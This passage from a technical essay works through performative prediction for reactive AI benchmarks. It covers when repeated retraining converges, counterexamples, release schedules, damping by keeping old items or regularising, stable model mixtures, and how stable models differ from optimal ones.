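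Changing units does not help. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that rescaling the parameters can make ε look smaller but leaves εβ/γ unchanged. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that some problems converge no faster than the theorem guarantees, so the rate cannot be improved in general. The caution example is one of these problems.

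How fast the rounds settle matters as much as whether they settle. Reducing the distance from the stable point to a hundredth of its starting value takes 7 rounds if εβ/γ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. If a round takes six months, 44 rounds take 22 years, and few benchmarks would react in the same way for that long.

Just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model becomes much harder in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which there is probably no efficient method. This remains true when the loss is quadratic and the data move in proportion to the parameters, as in the caution example, if the model has many parameters and each has an upper and lower bound. Many benchmarks above 1 may still be easy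 to stabilize by other means, because the result is only about the hardest cases.

### What fails without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples in which retraining fails because one assumption does not hold. In each example, the outcome is a single number y that depends on the deployed model.

If the data react too strongly to the model, retraining can fail even with a well-behaved loss. Suppose y = 1 + εθ with squared loss, so that the data move towards the model. At ε = 1, every round adds 1 to θ and no stable model exists. Above 1, a stable model exists, but retraining from any other starting point diverges to plus or minus infinity. The caution benchmark also diverges when its reaction is too strong, but it overshoots in alternate directions. An evaluator should therefore suspect that the benchmark moves towards the models if they keep moving further in one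 direction, and away from them if they alternate.

Without strong convexity, even a tiny reaction can prevent convergence. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let y = εθ. If the current θ is positive, y is positive too, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the loss is now lowest at θ = 1. The models alternate between −1 and 1 forever, although 0 is stable. This happens because the loss is a straight line in θ, so a small change in slope from positive to negative moves the minimum from one end to the other. Something similar can happen when a developer only chooses between two finished models, since a small change in the items can reverse the choice.

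The example without smoothness resembles a test with a pass mark. Its loss is C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. The first term stops falling once yθ reaches −1, which is the pass mark. If C is large, retraining picks the passing model closest to 1. Starting from θ = 2, a model passes if it is at or below −1/(2ε), so retraining moves to −1/(2ε). There y = −1/2, so passing requires θ of at least 2, and retraining returns to 2. With ε = 0.1, the models alternate between 2 and −5. A smaller ε makes the swing wider because it moves the pass mark at −1/(2ε) further away.

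### A benchmark that tests whatever the model lacks

The last way the theorem's guarantee can fail is if the data's reaction to the model has no finite sensitivity. Suppose the model is a number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and every data point has y = 0 if θ ≥ 1/2 and y = 1 otherwise. A model at 0 moves the data to 1, so retraining gives 1. That moves the data to 0, retraining gives 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists, because it would have to equal the y value it produces, and every θ of at least 1/2 produces 0 while every θ below 1/2 produces 1.

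Suppose a benchmark always tests whichever of two skills the current model lacks: refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones. If the model leans towards refusing, the benchmark's writers test it only on harmless requests, and if it leans towards answering, they test it only on harmful ones. Developers who retrain on the latest items then alternate between a model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing.

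The scores would be misleading in both directions. Each new model has a loss of 0 on the items its developers trained it on and a loss of 1, the worst possible, on the items written in response. Someone who saw only the loss of 0 would think the problem was solved in every round. The performatively optimal model, at θ = 1/2, has a loss of 1/4, but retraining never produces it because, for either set of items, one of the extreme models has a lower loss.

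No stable model exists here because of the jump. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists whenever the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameter range is closed and bounded. This resembles the 1954 continuity condition for public forecasts. If the writers instead raised the share of harmless requests steadily from none at θ = 0.4 to all at θ = 0.6, a model at 1/2 would be stable. But ε would be 5, far above the limit of 1 for this loss, and developers who started from either extreme would still alternate between the two.

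A suite that its makers replace at saturation has the same kind of jump, but it need not produce a cycle, because the makers normally introduce a new suite rather than bring back one that models have already solved. The convergence theorem does not apply to the resulting sequence of fresh starts.

### Small steps and limited samples

Developers often update an existing model instead of fitting a new one from scratch. In the simplest version, they move θ a short distance against the average gradient on the current data:

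θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average gradient on D(θₜ)),

where η is the step size. Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee convergence for this method only under a stricter condition than for full retraining. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues closed the gap. They showed that suitable gradient steps converge whenever ε < γ/β, and that at or above this limit they can fail whatever step sizes the developer chooses. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it, below the limit the gradient on today's data is always less than 90 degrees away from the gradient on the stable model's data. A small enough step therefore still makes progress, even though the data are not yet the right ones.

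Small gradient steps can converge when full retraining diverges, depending on which way the data react to the model. In the caution example, each step multiplies the distance from the stable model by 1 − η(1 + k). With k = 1.5 and η = 0.2, this factor is 0.5, so the models move from 0 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, approaching 0.4, while full retraining diverges. If the data instead follow the model with a strength ε above 1, the factor is 1 + η(ε − 1), so the distance grows whatever the step size. For a linear model with squared loss, Hardt (2026) proved in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that the steps converge however strongly the benchmark pushes away, even if the developer sees only one data point before each step, provided the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate.

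The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, a bank scored loan applicants with logistic regression, and the applicants adjusted features such as their number of open credit lines. Full retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε, even though only one of them, 0.01, met the theorem's condition, and it diverged for large values. Failing the condition is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark will diverge.

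So far each round has used the whole distribution, but a real benchmark has a limited number of items. With limited samples, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable model and stays there, and only if ε < γ/(2β). To get within distance r of the stable model, their guarantee needs a number of samples that grows as (1/(εr))ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions in the data. If εr = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies that number by ten, which makes the guarantee useless for text or images. Later work avoids this exponential growth. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a developer who retrains repeatedly and then picks at random among the resulting models approaches stability efficiently, without any assumption about the distribution map.

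The reaction also amplifies sampling noise. Suppose that in the caution example, the limited number of items adds an independent random error to each retrained model. The benchmark reacts to that error, which shifts the next model by k times as much in the opposite direction. In the long run, the models scatter around the stable value with a standard deviation 1/√(1 − k²) times that of a single error. This factor is 1.15 for k = 0.5 and 2.3 for k = 0.9. Scores can therefore keep fluctuating noticeably even after the benchmark has settled on average.

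### Releasing often or rarely

A developer can update a model many times in private before releasing it, and the benchmark changes only in response to what its writers or attackers see. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two release schedules. In "greedy deploy", the developer takes one gradient step on one data point and releases the result. In "lazy deploy", the developer takes many steps on data from the last release before the next one, so each release comes close to a full retraining. Both schedules converge to the stable model if ε < γ/β.

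Ignoring constant factors, a developer who releases frequently needs about 10,000 data points and 10,000 releases to bring the average squared distance down to 0.0001. A developer who releases rarely, and each round collects a number of data points that grows with the square of the round number, needs only about 100 releases but around a million data points. In the theory, batches that grow faster reduce both the releases and the data points needed.

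In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, frequent release did better when the reaction was weak, and rare release did better when it was strong. One of the simulations estimated the mean of a quantity that moved towards the published estimate. Their theory suggests that frequent release does worse under a strong reaction because its progress depends on the difference γ − εβ, which approaches zero as the reaction nears the limit. With rare release, each private fit uses data that do not change, so the reaction does not slow the fitting.

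This advice can be wrong when a benchmark's data move away from the model. For example, consider a reaction of strength 0.9 with no noise. If the data follow the model, full retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by 0.9 per release and a gradient step with η = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.95, so full retraining is better. If the data move away, full retraining overshoots the stable model and still multiplies the distance by 0.9, but the gradient step multiplies it by only 0.05. Data from reactive tests that target a model's weaknesses are more likely to move away, so knowing the direction of the reaction helps in choosing a schedule.

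Shifts in the data that are unrelated to the model complicate both schedules. Lee and Zrnic analysed this case, and their guarantee for frequent release requires the stable model's movement to shrink toward zero quickly enough.

What counts as a release depends on the benchmark. A company may train a model for months before the writers on a platform like Dynabench see it. An automated audit selects new probes for every checkpoint, so a developer who audits each checkpoint and trains on the results is releasing frequently, even if the public never sees those checkpoints.

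### What a benchmark owner can check

Nobody can verify the theorem's condition for the models that most benchmarks test. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which has only one minimum, but a neural network's loss has many minima that differ only in the order of the network's internal units. The sensitivity ε must also hold as a bound over all pairs of models, most of which no one will ever build.

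Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, replaced these assumptions with others. In their version the data depend on the model's predictions and not directly on its parameters. The loss needs to be strongly convex only in the predictions, which is true of squared error whatever the network looks like. They also assume that the slope of the loss with respect to a prediction never exceeds some number M. Another number, C, limits how much less weight a release can give to the inputs on which two models differ. They measure the movement of the data by the χ² divergence, which compares the probability of each data point before and after. If q is the largest such divergence per unit of squared change in the predictions, retraining converges when

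√(Cq) · M/γ < 1.

This result requires that averaging the predictions of any two available models gives another available model, and networks of a fixed size generally do not meet this requirement. For these networks and squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues proved the weaker result that retraining reaches the neighbourhood of a stable model if twice the quantity above is below 1. The neighbourhood is smaller when the networks can approximate the best predictions more closely. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the condition for the first result by measuring sensitivity slightly differently.

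The new assumptions also exclude benchmarks that add new kinds of items, because the χ² divergence is infinite if a release leads to items that were previously impossible. The earth mover's distance would allow new items, but Mofakhami and colleagues constructed a case in which retraining can alternate forever if the assumptions use this distance, however small the sensitivity.

One test of the theory used simulated loan applicants who, if rejected, resubmitted with some features replaced at random. The model was a network with one hidden layer of six units. The theory guarantees that retraining settles if every applicant has more than about a 67% chance of rejection, because most resubmissions then happen whatever the model predicts. As expected, retraining settled when the minimum chance of rejection was set to 70% and to 90%. This is some evidence that the approach works for neural networks,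 but the network tested was far smaller than a language model.

*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) analyzes gradient training with a smooth loss that need not be convex in any variable. It guarantees only that training approaches a point where the average gradient on the model's own data is small. Small changes to the model would then bring little improvement, but a very different model might still do better on the same data.

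Hardt shows that if the reaction is linear and constant, a benchmark owner can calculate its strength and the stable model from two consecutive retrainings, even if the rounds are diverging. In the caution example with k = 1.5, the first three models are 0, 1 and −0.5, so the changes are +1 and −1.5 and their ratio is −1.5. The minus sign means that the benchmark pushes away, and the size of the ratio is k. The stable model is then (1 + 1.5 × 0)/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, although no model has come near it. For real models, the owner would have to replace θ with a measure of behaviour, such as the refusal rate on an anchor set.

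The size of the latest change is a less reliable guide. If a benchmark follows the models with a strength of 0.95, the model is still 0.19 from the stable one after a round that changes it by 0.01. If the benchmark pushes away with the same strength, the remaining distance is less than 0.005. The owner of a benchmark that follows the models may therefore stop much too early by stopping when the scores stop moving.

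The two-step estimate needs changes that are large compared with the sampling noise, so it works best when the benchmark is far from settled. It also fails if anything else changes in the meantime. Suppose k is 0.5, but a new policy raises a from 1 to 1.3 after the first round. The models are 0, 1 and 0.8, so the ratio of successive changes is −0.2 and the owner would estimate k as 0.2. One more round gives 0.9 and a new ratio of −0.5. Because the two ratios disagree, the owner could tell that the reaction was not constant and linear, but not which estimate to believe.

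## Steadying a benchmark that reacts strongly

Once εβ/γ exceeds 1, retraining may never settle, and finding a stable model by any other method can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the search is PPAD-complete. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution, because a chain of simple steps leads to one from a known starting point, but the chain can be extremely long and nobody knows a general shortcut. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

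The proof builds a benchmark from a problem that is hard in general, which is to find a model θ with T(θ) = θ, where T is a continuous rule that maps each model in some bounded range to a model in that range. The benchmark responds so that retraining on the data from θ gives (1 − c)θ + cT(θ), where c is small. Each retraining barely changes the model, and εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. But retraining leaves θ unchanged exactly when T(θ) = θ, so finding a stable model is at least as hard as the original problem.

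The reaction strength at which the problem becomes hard depends on the accuracy required. If the searcher accepts an error of g, where g = 0 means an exactly stable model, the problem is already hard at a strength of 1 + g/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for g = 0.001. Another result in the same work doesn't depend on any conjecture about computing. If a searcher can learn about the benchmark only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining produces from it, the number of trials needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

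By contrast, finding the stable model in the caution example from the previous section takes one line of algebra. Even with thousands of parameters, a linear reaction only requires solving linear equations, unless the parameters have upper and lower limits. The remaining difficulty is making repeated rounds settle. The benchmark's makers can help by keeping old items, and developers can help by penalising extreme models, but whether either remedy works depends on the kind of reaction. Releasing a random mixture of models works for a much wider range of reactions, but there is then no longer a single stable model.

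### Keeping old items

In the caution example, the level of caution that scores best on new items is a − kθ. With a = 1 and k = 1.5, each full retraining moves the model further from the stable model at 0.4. Suppose instead the makers replace only a share δ of the items each round, as in the earlier formula for a benchmark with memory from *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020).

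Let m be the level of caution that scores best on the whole pool of items. A developer who retrains on the pool releases the model θ = m, and the new items then have a best level of a − km. With squared loss, the best level for a mixed pool is the weighted average of the best levels for its parts, so m becomes

(1 − δ)m + δ(a − km) = (1 − δ(1 + k))m + δa.

The stable model is still a/(1 + k), but each round now multiplies the distance from it by 1 − δ(1 + k) instead of −k. The rounds settle if δ is less than 2/(1 + k), which is 0.8 for k = 1.5. With k = 1.5, replacing half of the items (δ = 0.5) gives a factor of −0.25. Replacing 40% gives a factor of zero, so a single round reaches the stable model. The formula is the same as for small gradient steps, with δ in place of the step size η. The benchmark's makers can therefore make the change in each round smaller even if every developer retrains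 fully.

The makers could also add an equal batch of items each round and never remove any. New items would then make up a smaller share of the pool every time, and in this example the rounds eventually settle however hard the benchmark pushes away. For k = 1.5, the models are:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All items replaced | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.625 | never |
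| Half replaced | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.4 |
| None removed | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.4 |

Keeping old items also reduces the effect of sampling noise. With k = 0.9 and full replacement, the models scatter around the stable value by 2.3 times the error of a single retraining. If the makers replace only a random half of the items and keep the benchmark the same size, the scatter falls to about 0.9 times that error.

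A benchmark that never removes items responds more slowly to new failures. In the twentieth round, the newest batch is only 5% of the pool, so a serious weakness that the writers have just discovered hardly affects the score. Keeping old items also steadies the benchmark only if developers care about the whole pool. If the leaderboard ranks models on new items alone, developers will train for those, and the rounds will diverge as before. The makers can still report the score on new items separately, but should not base the main ranking on it.

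Keeping old items doesn't steady the benchmark when it moves towards the models with a strength above 1. Suppose the best level is 1 + 1.5θ and a share δ of the items is replaced each round. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by 1 + 0.5δ. This is above 1 for every δ above 0, so replacing fewer items only slows the divergence.

Replacing only some of the items each round also cannot create a stable model where none exists. In the threshold example from the previous section, the data are 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and full retraining alternates between 0 and 1. If the makers replace a tenth of the items each round, the models end up between 0.45 and 0.55 and keep moving within that range, which is still a large improvement over full retraining.

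Permanently fixed items have a different effect from old items that the makers eventually retire. As an earlier section explained, they reduce the sensitivity to at most (1 − α)ε, where α is their share of the data. Lee and Zrnic proved that the convergence condition becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1. For k = 1.5, the rounds settle if more than a third of the items are fixed. Fixing items works whether the benchmark moves towards the models or away from them, but it usually changes where the rounds settle. If half of the items are fixed and have a best level of 1, the models settle at 0.571 instead of 0.4. The makers would need to justify their choice of fixed items, because it partly determines how cautious the final model is.

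Developers can get some of the same damping by keeping data from earlier releases. Khorsandi and colleagues analysed retraining on weighted combinations of past datasets, which has the same stable models as ordinary retraining. In a version of the theory that measures changes in the data by the χ² divergence, averaging the data from the last two releases raises the limit for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155. Their guarantees for longer averages are so far weaker. Under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no combination of past data can, on some problems, multiply the error by less than εβ/(2γ) per round, which is half the factor guaranteed for ordinary retraining.

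The caution example is much more favourable than the worst case. Averaging the last n releases makes the process settle whenever k is below n, because the errors alternate in direction and partly cancel. With k = 1.5, averaging two releases is enough, though the distance from the stable point shrinks by only about 13% per round in the long run.

Khorsandi and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated loan applicants like those in the previous section. They measured how much a model's loss changed when the data reacted to its release. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in early rounds, and the benefit was still visible after 50 rounds. Adding more datasets to the window helped further, but each addition helped less, and the time and memory needed grew in proportion to the window's length.

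### Penalising extreme models

A developer can also add a penalty that keeps the model's predictions small. Developers usually use this technique, called regularisation, to prevent overfitting. Hardt shows that it can also control a strong reaction, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model.

Suppose that after the release of a model f, the average outcome for an input x is

s(x) + b·f(x).

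Hardt calls s(x) the stable signal, because no model influences it. The number b is the strength of the feedback, positive if outcomes follow the predictions and negative if they move away from them. In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long people watch a video. The stable signal is the video's quality, and the feedback comes from the platform showing a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch time.

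If the developer minimises squared error plus λ times the squared prediction, each new model is

fₜ₊₁(x) = (s(x) + b·fₜ(x)) / (1 + λ).

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the final model by b/(1 + λ), so retraining settles whenever 1 + λ is larger than the absolute value of b. The final model is s(x)/(1 + λ − b). With a large enough λ, retraining settles for any strength of feedback.

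With the penalty, the final predictions are proportional to the stable signal s, so they rank the inputs correctly even when s is much weaker than the feedback. If s were zero everywhere, the penalty would shrink every prediction to zero. Suppose a tenth of each outcome depends on a video's quality and nine tenths on the platform's last prediction. The distance from the final model then shrinks by a tenth per round even without a penalty, and the predictions converge to the video's quality.

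In the caution example, the stable signal is a = 1 and the feedback is b = −1.5. With λ = 1 the factor is −0.75, so the models now settle toward 0.286. Starting from 0, the next four models are 0.5, 0.125, 0.406 and 0.195.

The model with θ = 0.286 is not the stable model of the original benchmark. When it is in use, the level of caution that scores best is 0.571, twice as high, so a rival who drops the penalty can get a better score. The penalty therefore steadies a competitive benchmark only if developers agree to use it or the benchmark's makers build it into the scoring rule.

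If b and λ are known, the developer can correct for the penalty by multiplying the final model by (1 + λ − b)/(1 − b). In this example the multiplier is 1.4 and the corrected model is 0.4. The correction can be drastic when outcomes follow predictions strongly. With s = 1, b = 3 and λ = 3, penalised retraining settles at 1, but the stable model without the penalty is at −0.5. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding regularisation just to meet the convergence condition can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the caution example, a very large penalty would produce a model that refuses almost nothing, simply because the penalty pulls towards zero.

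Penalising the change from the last model, instead of the size of the predictions, avoids this bias. With λ = 1, the caution example then behaves exactly as if the makers replaced half of the items, and it settles at 0.4. But this result depends on the benchmark moving in the opposite direction to the model. Khorsandi and colleagues found that penalising change does not improve the general convergence guarantee.

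The ranking of inputs is also less reliable if the strength of the feedback varies. Suppose one category of requests has s = 1 and b = −1.5, while another has s = 0.8 and no feedback. With λ = 1, the final levels of caution are 0.286 and 0.4. The first category has the stronger signal but ends up with the lower level because its writers push back.

The previous section used Hardt's two-step method to find the stable model from the diverging values 0, 1 and −0.5. The method also works with a penalty. The penalised values 0, 0.5 and 0.125 change by +0.5 and then −0.375, a ratio of −0.75. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + λ = 2 gives b = −1.5. The stable signal is 2 × (0.5 + 0.75 × 0) = 1, and the stable model is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. If the feedback varies between categories, a developer can repeat the calculation for each one.

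Finding the stable model this way does not make retraining converge to it. If a developer releases θ = 0.41 instead of 0.4 and then goes back to full retraining with k = 1.5, the error grows from 0.01 to about 0.11 in six rounds. The developer has to stop retraining at the calculated value or combine the calculation with damping.

The penalty is more robust than the two-step calculation when the benchmark also changes for outside reasons. The calculation can give wrong answers if s or b changes between rounds. With a large enough penalty, the influence of the first model still fades geometrically, even if there is no longer a fixed model to settle on. If the outside changes repeat in a cycle, the models eventually follow a cycle of the same length.

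These results cover benchmarks that change how often each kind of input appears, but not benchmarks that add inputs that were previously impossible. They also assume that the developer can fit the best prediction for every input. Hardt extends the basic recursion to linear models with fewer parameters and to outcomes such as pass or fail, but the best prediction must still depend linearly on the previous model. It does not if item writers react only when a score crosses a threshold.

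Hardt also gives a method for cases where only the ranking of predictions matters. After each retraining, the developer rescales all the predictions so that their overall size is 1. The predictions then converge to the stable signal's ranking without a penalty, however strong the positive feedback is. If the stable signal has strength 1 and the feedback has strength 9, the angle between the predictions and the signal shrinks by roughly a tenth or more each round.

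This method can fail on adversarial benchmarks, because their feedback is usually negative. Suppose there is one input with s = 1 and b = −1.5. A prediction of 1 leads to an outcome of −0.5, which the developer rescales to −1. A prediction of −1 then leads to an outcome of 2.5, which the developer rescales to 1. The predictions alternate between 1 and −1 forever. A developer should therefore check the direction of the feedback before relying on rescaling.

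### Releasing a mixture of models

If no single model is stable, or if no one can find one that is, a developer can still release models at random in fixed proportions. This mixture is stable if no single alternative has a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. The developer can measure the mixture's loss by drawing a model from it, letting the data react to that model, scoring that model on the resulting data, and averaging over many draws.

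*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* uses regret to prove that, for many ordinary learning methods, picking at random among the retrained models approaches stability. Regret after T rounds is the total loss of the models the developer released, each measured on the data that followed its release, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on all those data. A no-regret learner is a method whose regret per round approaches zero on any data, even data that an opponent chooses after seeing each model.

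On average, a mixture that gives equal weight to all T released models has a loss equal to the developer's average loss over the T rounds. Apart from sampling error, the best single alternative on the mixture's data has the same loss as the best single model in hindsight. The gap between these two losses is the regret per round, so it approaches zero. The proof needs no assumption about the distribution map, because the no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data.

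Plain retraining does not have this property, because it uses only the latest data. In the threshold example, its loss is 1 in every round, whereas a fixed model at 1/2 would have had a loss of 1/4 on the same data, so the regret stays at 3/4 per round. Fitting all past data is enough to fix this. Starting from 0, the models are

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, …

Each model after the first is the average of all outcomes so far, and the models approach 1/2. For this loss, the theorem guarantees that the average gap after T rounds is at most (ln T + 1)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds.

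This guarantee holds for fitting all past data when the loss is strongly convex, as in this example. When the loss is only convex, gradient descent with suitable step sizes also produces a stable mixture, but the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T.

The result also covers several developers. An earlier guarantee required the squares of the developers' values of εβ/γ to add up to less than 1. If each had a value of 0.4, six developers would meet this condition but seven would not. The guarantee for no-regret learners holds for any number of developers. However, the stable mixture consists of combinations of models from the same round, so developers who each drew an old model independently could produce different data and lose the guarantee.

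If a benchmark keeps old items, its data depend on the order in which models are released as well as on the models themselves. The theorem then shows only that no fixed model would have done noticeably better on average over the rounds that actually took place. Releasing the same models again in a random order might produce different data.

Releasing many models is expensive. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs about d·log(1/g) releases, where d is the number of parameters and g is the gap the developer will accept. The older method needs more, with a number of releases that grows as a power of 1/g. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when g is below 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case.

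In the threshold example, the idea amounts to repeated halving. The developer first releases θ = 1/2. The data are 0, so a lower θ would reduce the loss. The developer then tries 1/4, where the data are 1 and a higher θ would reduce the loss. The next trials are 3/8 and 7/16. After four releases, the developer mixes 1/2 and 7/16, at about 53% and 47%, so that their opposite pulls on θ cancel. This mixture has a gap of about 0.03. An equal mixture of the first four models produced by fitting all past data has a gap of 0.42.

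The faster method's advantage depends on d, the number of parameters, being small. For ten parameters and a gap of 0.001, d·log(1/g) is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For a language model with billions of parameters, d·log(1/g) is in the billions, and ordinary no-regret learning would need fewer releases. The faster method is more realistic for a few adjustable settings, such as how readily a model refuses different kinds of requests.

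The developer can sometimes replace the mixture with a single model. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the assumptions of the basic theorem hold and εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the parameters in their mixture is approximately stable. The number of releases needed does not grow as εβ/γ approaches 1, unlike the number of rounds of ordinary retraining. If εβ/γ is above 1, the average may not be stable. In the threshold example, the mixture averages 0.47, but releasing that model alone moves all the data to 1, and retraining would then return 1.

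A mixture's stability therefore implies little about any single model in it. The model 2/5 has a loss of 0.36 on its own data, while the model 1 would have a loss of zero on the same data. A developer who released only 2/5 and retrained on the resulting data would restart the alternation. To keep the mixture stable, the developer has to judge alternatives on data from all the models in the mixture.

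The theorem also requires the people who write the items to respond to one model at a time, drawn from the mixture. A platform could draw a model at random for each writing session and then pool the items. If the writers instead studied the whole mixture and designed items against it, the data would depend on the mixture itself, and the theorem would not apply as stated.

The convexity requirement also matters, because Farina and Perdomo show that with a non-convex loss, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Suppose that θ lies between 0 and 1, the data point z always equals the released θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as θ moves away from z. Every released model then has a loss of 1 on the data it produces. But for any mixture, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 has an average loss of at most 3/4 on the mixture's data, so switching to that model always lowers the average loss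 by at least 1/4. Neural networks have losses that are non-convex in their parameters, so the guarantee does not cover full retraining of a language model.

A stable mixture can also have a high loss. In the threshold example, it comes close to the performatively optimal model at 1/2, but this does not hold in general. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* points to cases in which the stable solutions have the highest performative risk.

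## Judging the state in which the rounds settle

Repeated rounds can settle on a bad model. An evaluator can judge the final model by three criteria. The first is stability, which means that retraining returns the same model. The second is optimality, which means that no available model has a lower performative risk. The third is low risk on a fixed population of cases that users care about, whose distribution stays the same whichever models are released.

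In the coin example, the best model depends on the goal. If users care about the coin as it was before any release, the best model for them is θ = 0.2, while the stable model is θ = 0.25 and the optimal one is θ = 1/3. In the caution example with k = 1.5, the model at θ = 0.4 is both stable and optimal. It matches the items its own release produces, so its performative risk is zero. But if users still need the level of caution that scored best at the start, the best model for them is θ = 1.

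### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the reaction is weak:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z·ε/γ.

Here θ_PO is any optimal model and θ_PS is any stable one. As before, ε is the sensitivity and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. L_z is the most a model's loss can change per unit of change in the data point.

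The proof compares the two models, which are a distance d apart, on the stable model's data. The stable model has the lowest risk on these data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's risk there is at least γd²/2 higher. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so its risk must fall by at least γd²/2 when its own data replace the stable model's. The two distributions are at most εd apart, so the fall is at most L_z·εd. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ L_z·εd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

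The bound is informative for the coin. If θ lies between 0 and 0.5, then L_z = 1, γ = 2 and ε = 0.2, so the stable and optimal models are at most 0.2 apart. The true distance is 0.083. In the caution example with k = 1.5 and θ between 0 and 1, L_z and ε are both 1.5 and γ is 1, so the bound is 4.5. This is useless because no two models are more than 1 apart.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the bound can be useless even when retraining converges, and that the stable model can be the worst one available. In the paper's example, the model θ produces the data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so the models converge to 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. If a developer starts at θ = 1, the performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14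 and then to −0.08 over the first two rounds. Each retraining lowers the risk on the current data, but the new model has a higher performative risk than the one it replaces. If θ can take a wider range of values, the gap between the stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

### When performative risk is easy to minimise

The performative risk in this example is concave (it curves downwards), although the loss on any fixed data point curves upwards. Perdomo and colleagues had already shown that this can happen even when ε is below γ/β, the limit below which retraining converges. It happens because θ affects the performative risk through both the model and the data. Here the loss contributes a curvature of γ = 1, but the reaction subtracts 2εβ = 1.5. A developer who lowers a concave risk in small steps ends up at an edge of the allowed range. With many parameters there can be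 many such end points, some much worse than others.

Miller and colleagues found conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so that small improvements lead to the optimal model. The main condition, mixture dominance, is about what happens when a developer releases a weighted average of two models' parameters. For any fixed model, the resulting items must be no harder on average than a mixture, with the same weights, of the items that the two models would have produced separately. Under this condition, the curvature of the performative risk is at least γ − 2εβ, so the risk is convex whenever ε ≤ γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining.

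The coin meets the condition and has β = γ = 2, so its threshold is ε = 1/2. This agrees with the formula for its performative risk, in which the coefficient of θ² is 1 − 2ε.

For some combinations of loss and reaction, the performative risk is convex however strong the reaction is. This is true of a linear model with squared loss when the reaction shifts every outcome in proportion to θ, as in the caution example. The performative risk in that example is (1 − (1 + k)θ)²/2, a parabola that becomes steeper as k grows. At k = 1.5, full retraining diverges, but a developer who could measure the performative risk of a few models would easily find the minimum at 0.4. A proportional shift does not guarantee convexity by itself. The data in the concave example also move in proportion to θ, but the loss is linear in z.

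Convexity does not guarantee that the stable model is optimal. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the data always average μ but have a standard deviation of εθ, so a larger θ makes them noisier. With μ = ε = 1 and a loss of (z − θ)²/2, the stable model is θ = 1, because the average is the best prediction for any fixed amount of noise. Its performative risk is 0.5. The model θ = 0.5 predicts below the average but makes the data less noisy, and its performative risk is 0.25.

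### What the current data reveal

Data from the current release are enough to check stability but not optimality, because they fill in a whole column of the grid of risks but only one cell of the diagonal.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected after their release give no reason to doubt them. In an extreme example from Miller and colleagues, the average outcome always equals the prediction. Every model is then stable, so checking for stability does not show which one is best. But outcomes also vary more when the prediction is larger, so only the model that predicts zero is optimal.

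Current data can still rule out some alternatives if the evaluator knows L_z and ε. Suppose that θ is in use and φ is an alternative. Releasing φ would move the data by at most ε‖φ − θ‖, so

PR(φ) ≥ Risk(φ, D(θ)) − L_z·ε‖φ − θ‖.

In the coin example, the stable model at 0.25 has a performative risk of 0.1875. On the data that the stable model produces, a model at distance d has a cross-risk of 0.1875 + d², and the reaction to its release could lower this by at most 0.2d. No model more than 0.2 away can therefore beat the stable one. The theorem gives the same distance, but the evaluator can work it out here without another release. A closer model could still be better. For example, the model at 1/3 has a cross-risk of 0.1944, but its performative risk could be as low as 0.178. The actual value is 0.1833, which the evaluator can learn only if someone releases the model.

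### Searching for the optimal model

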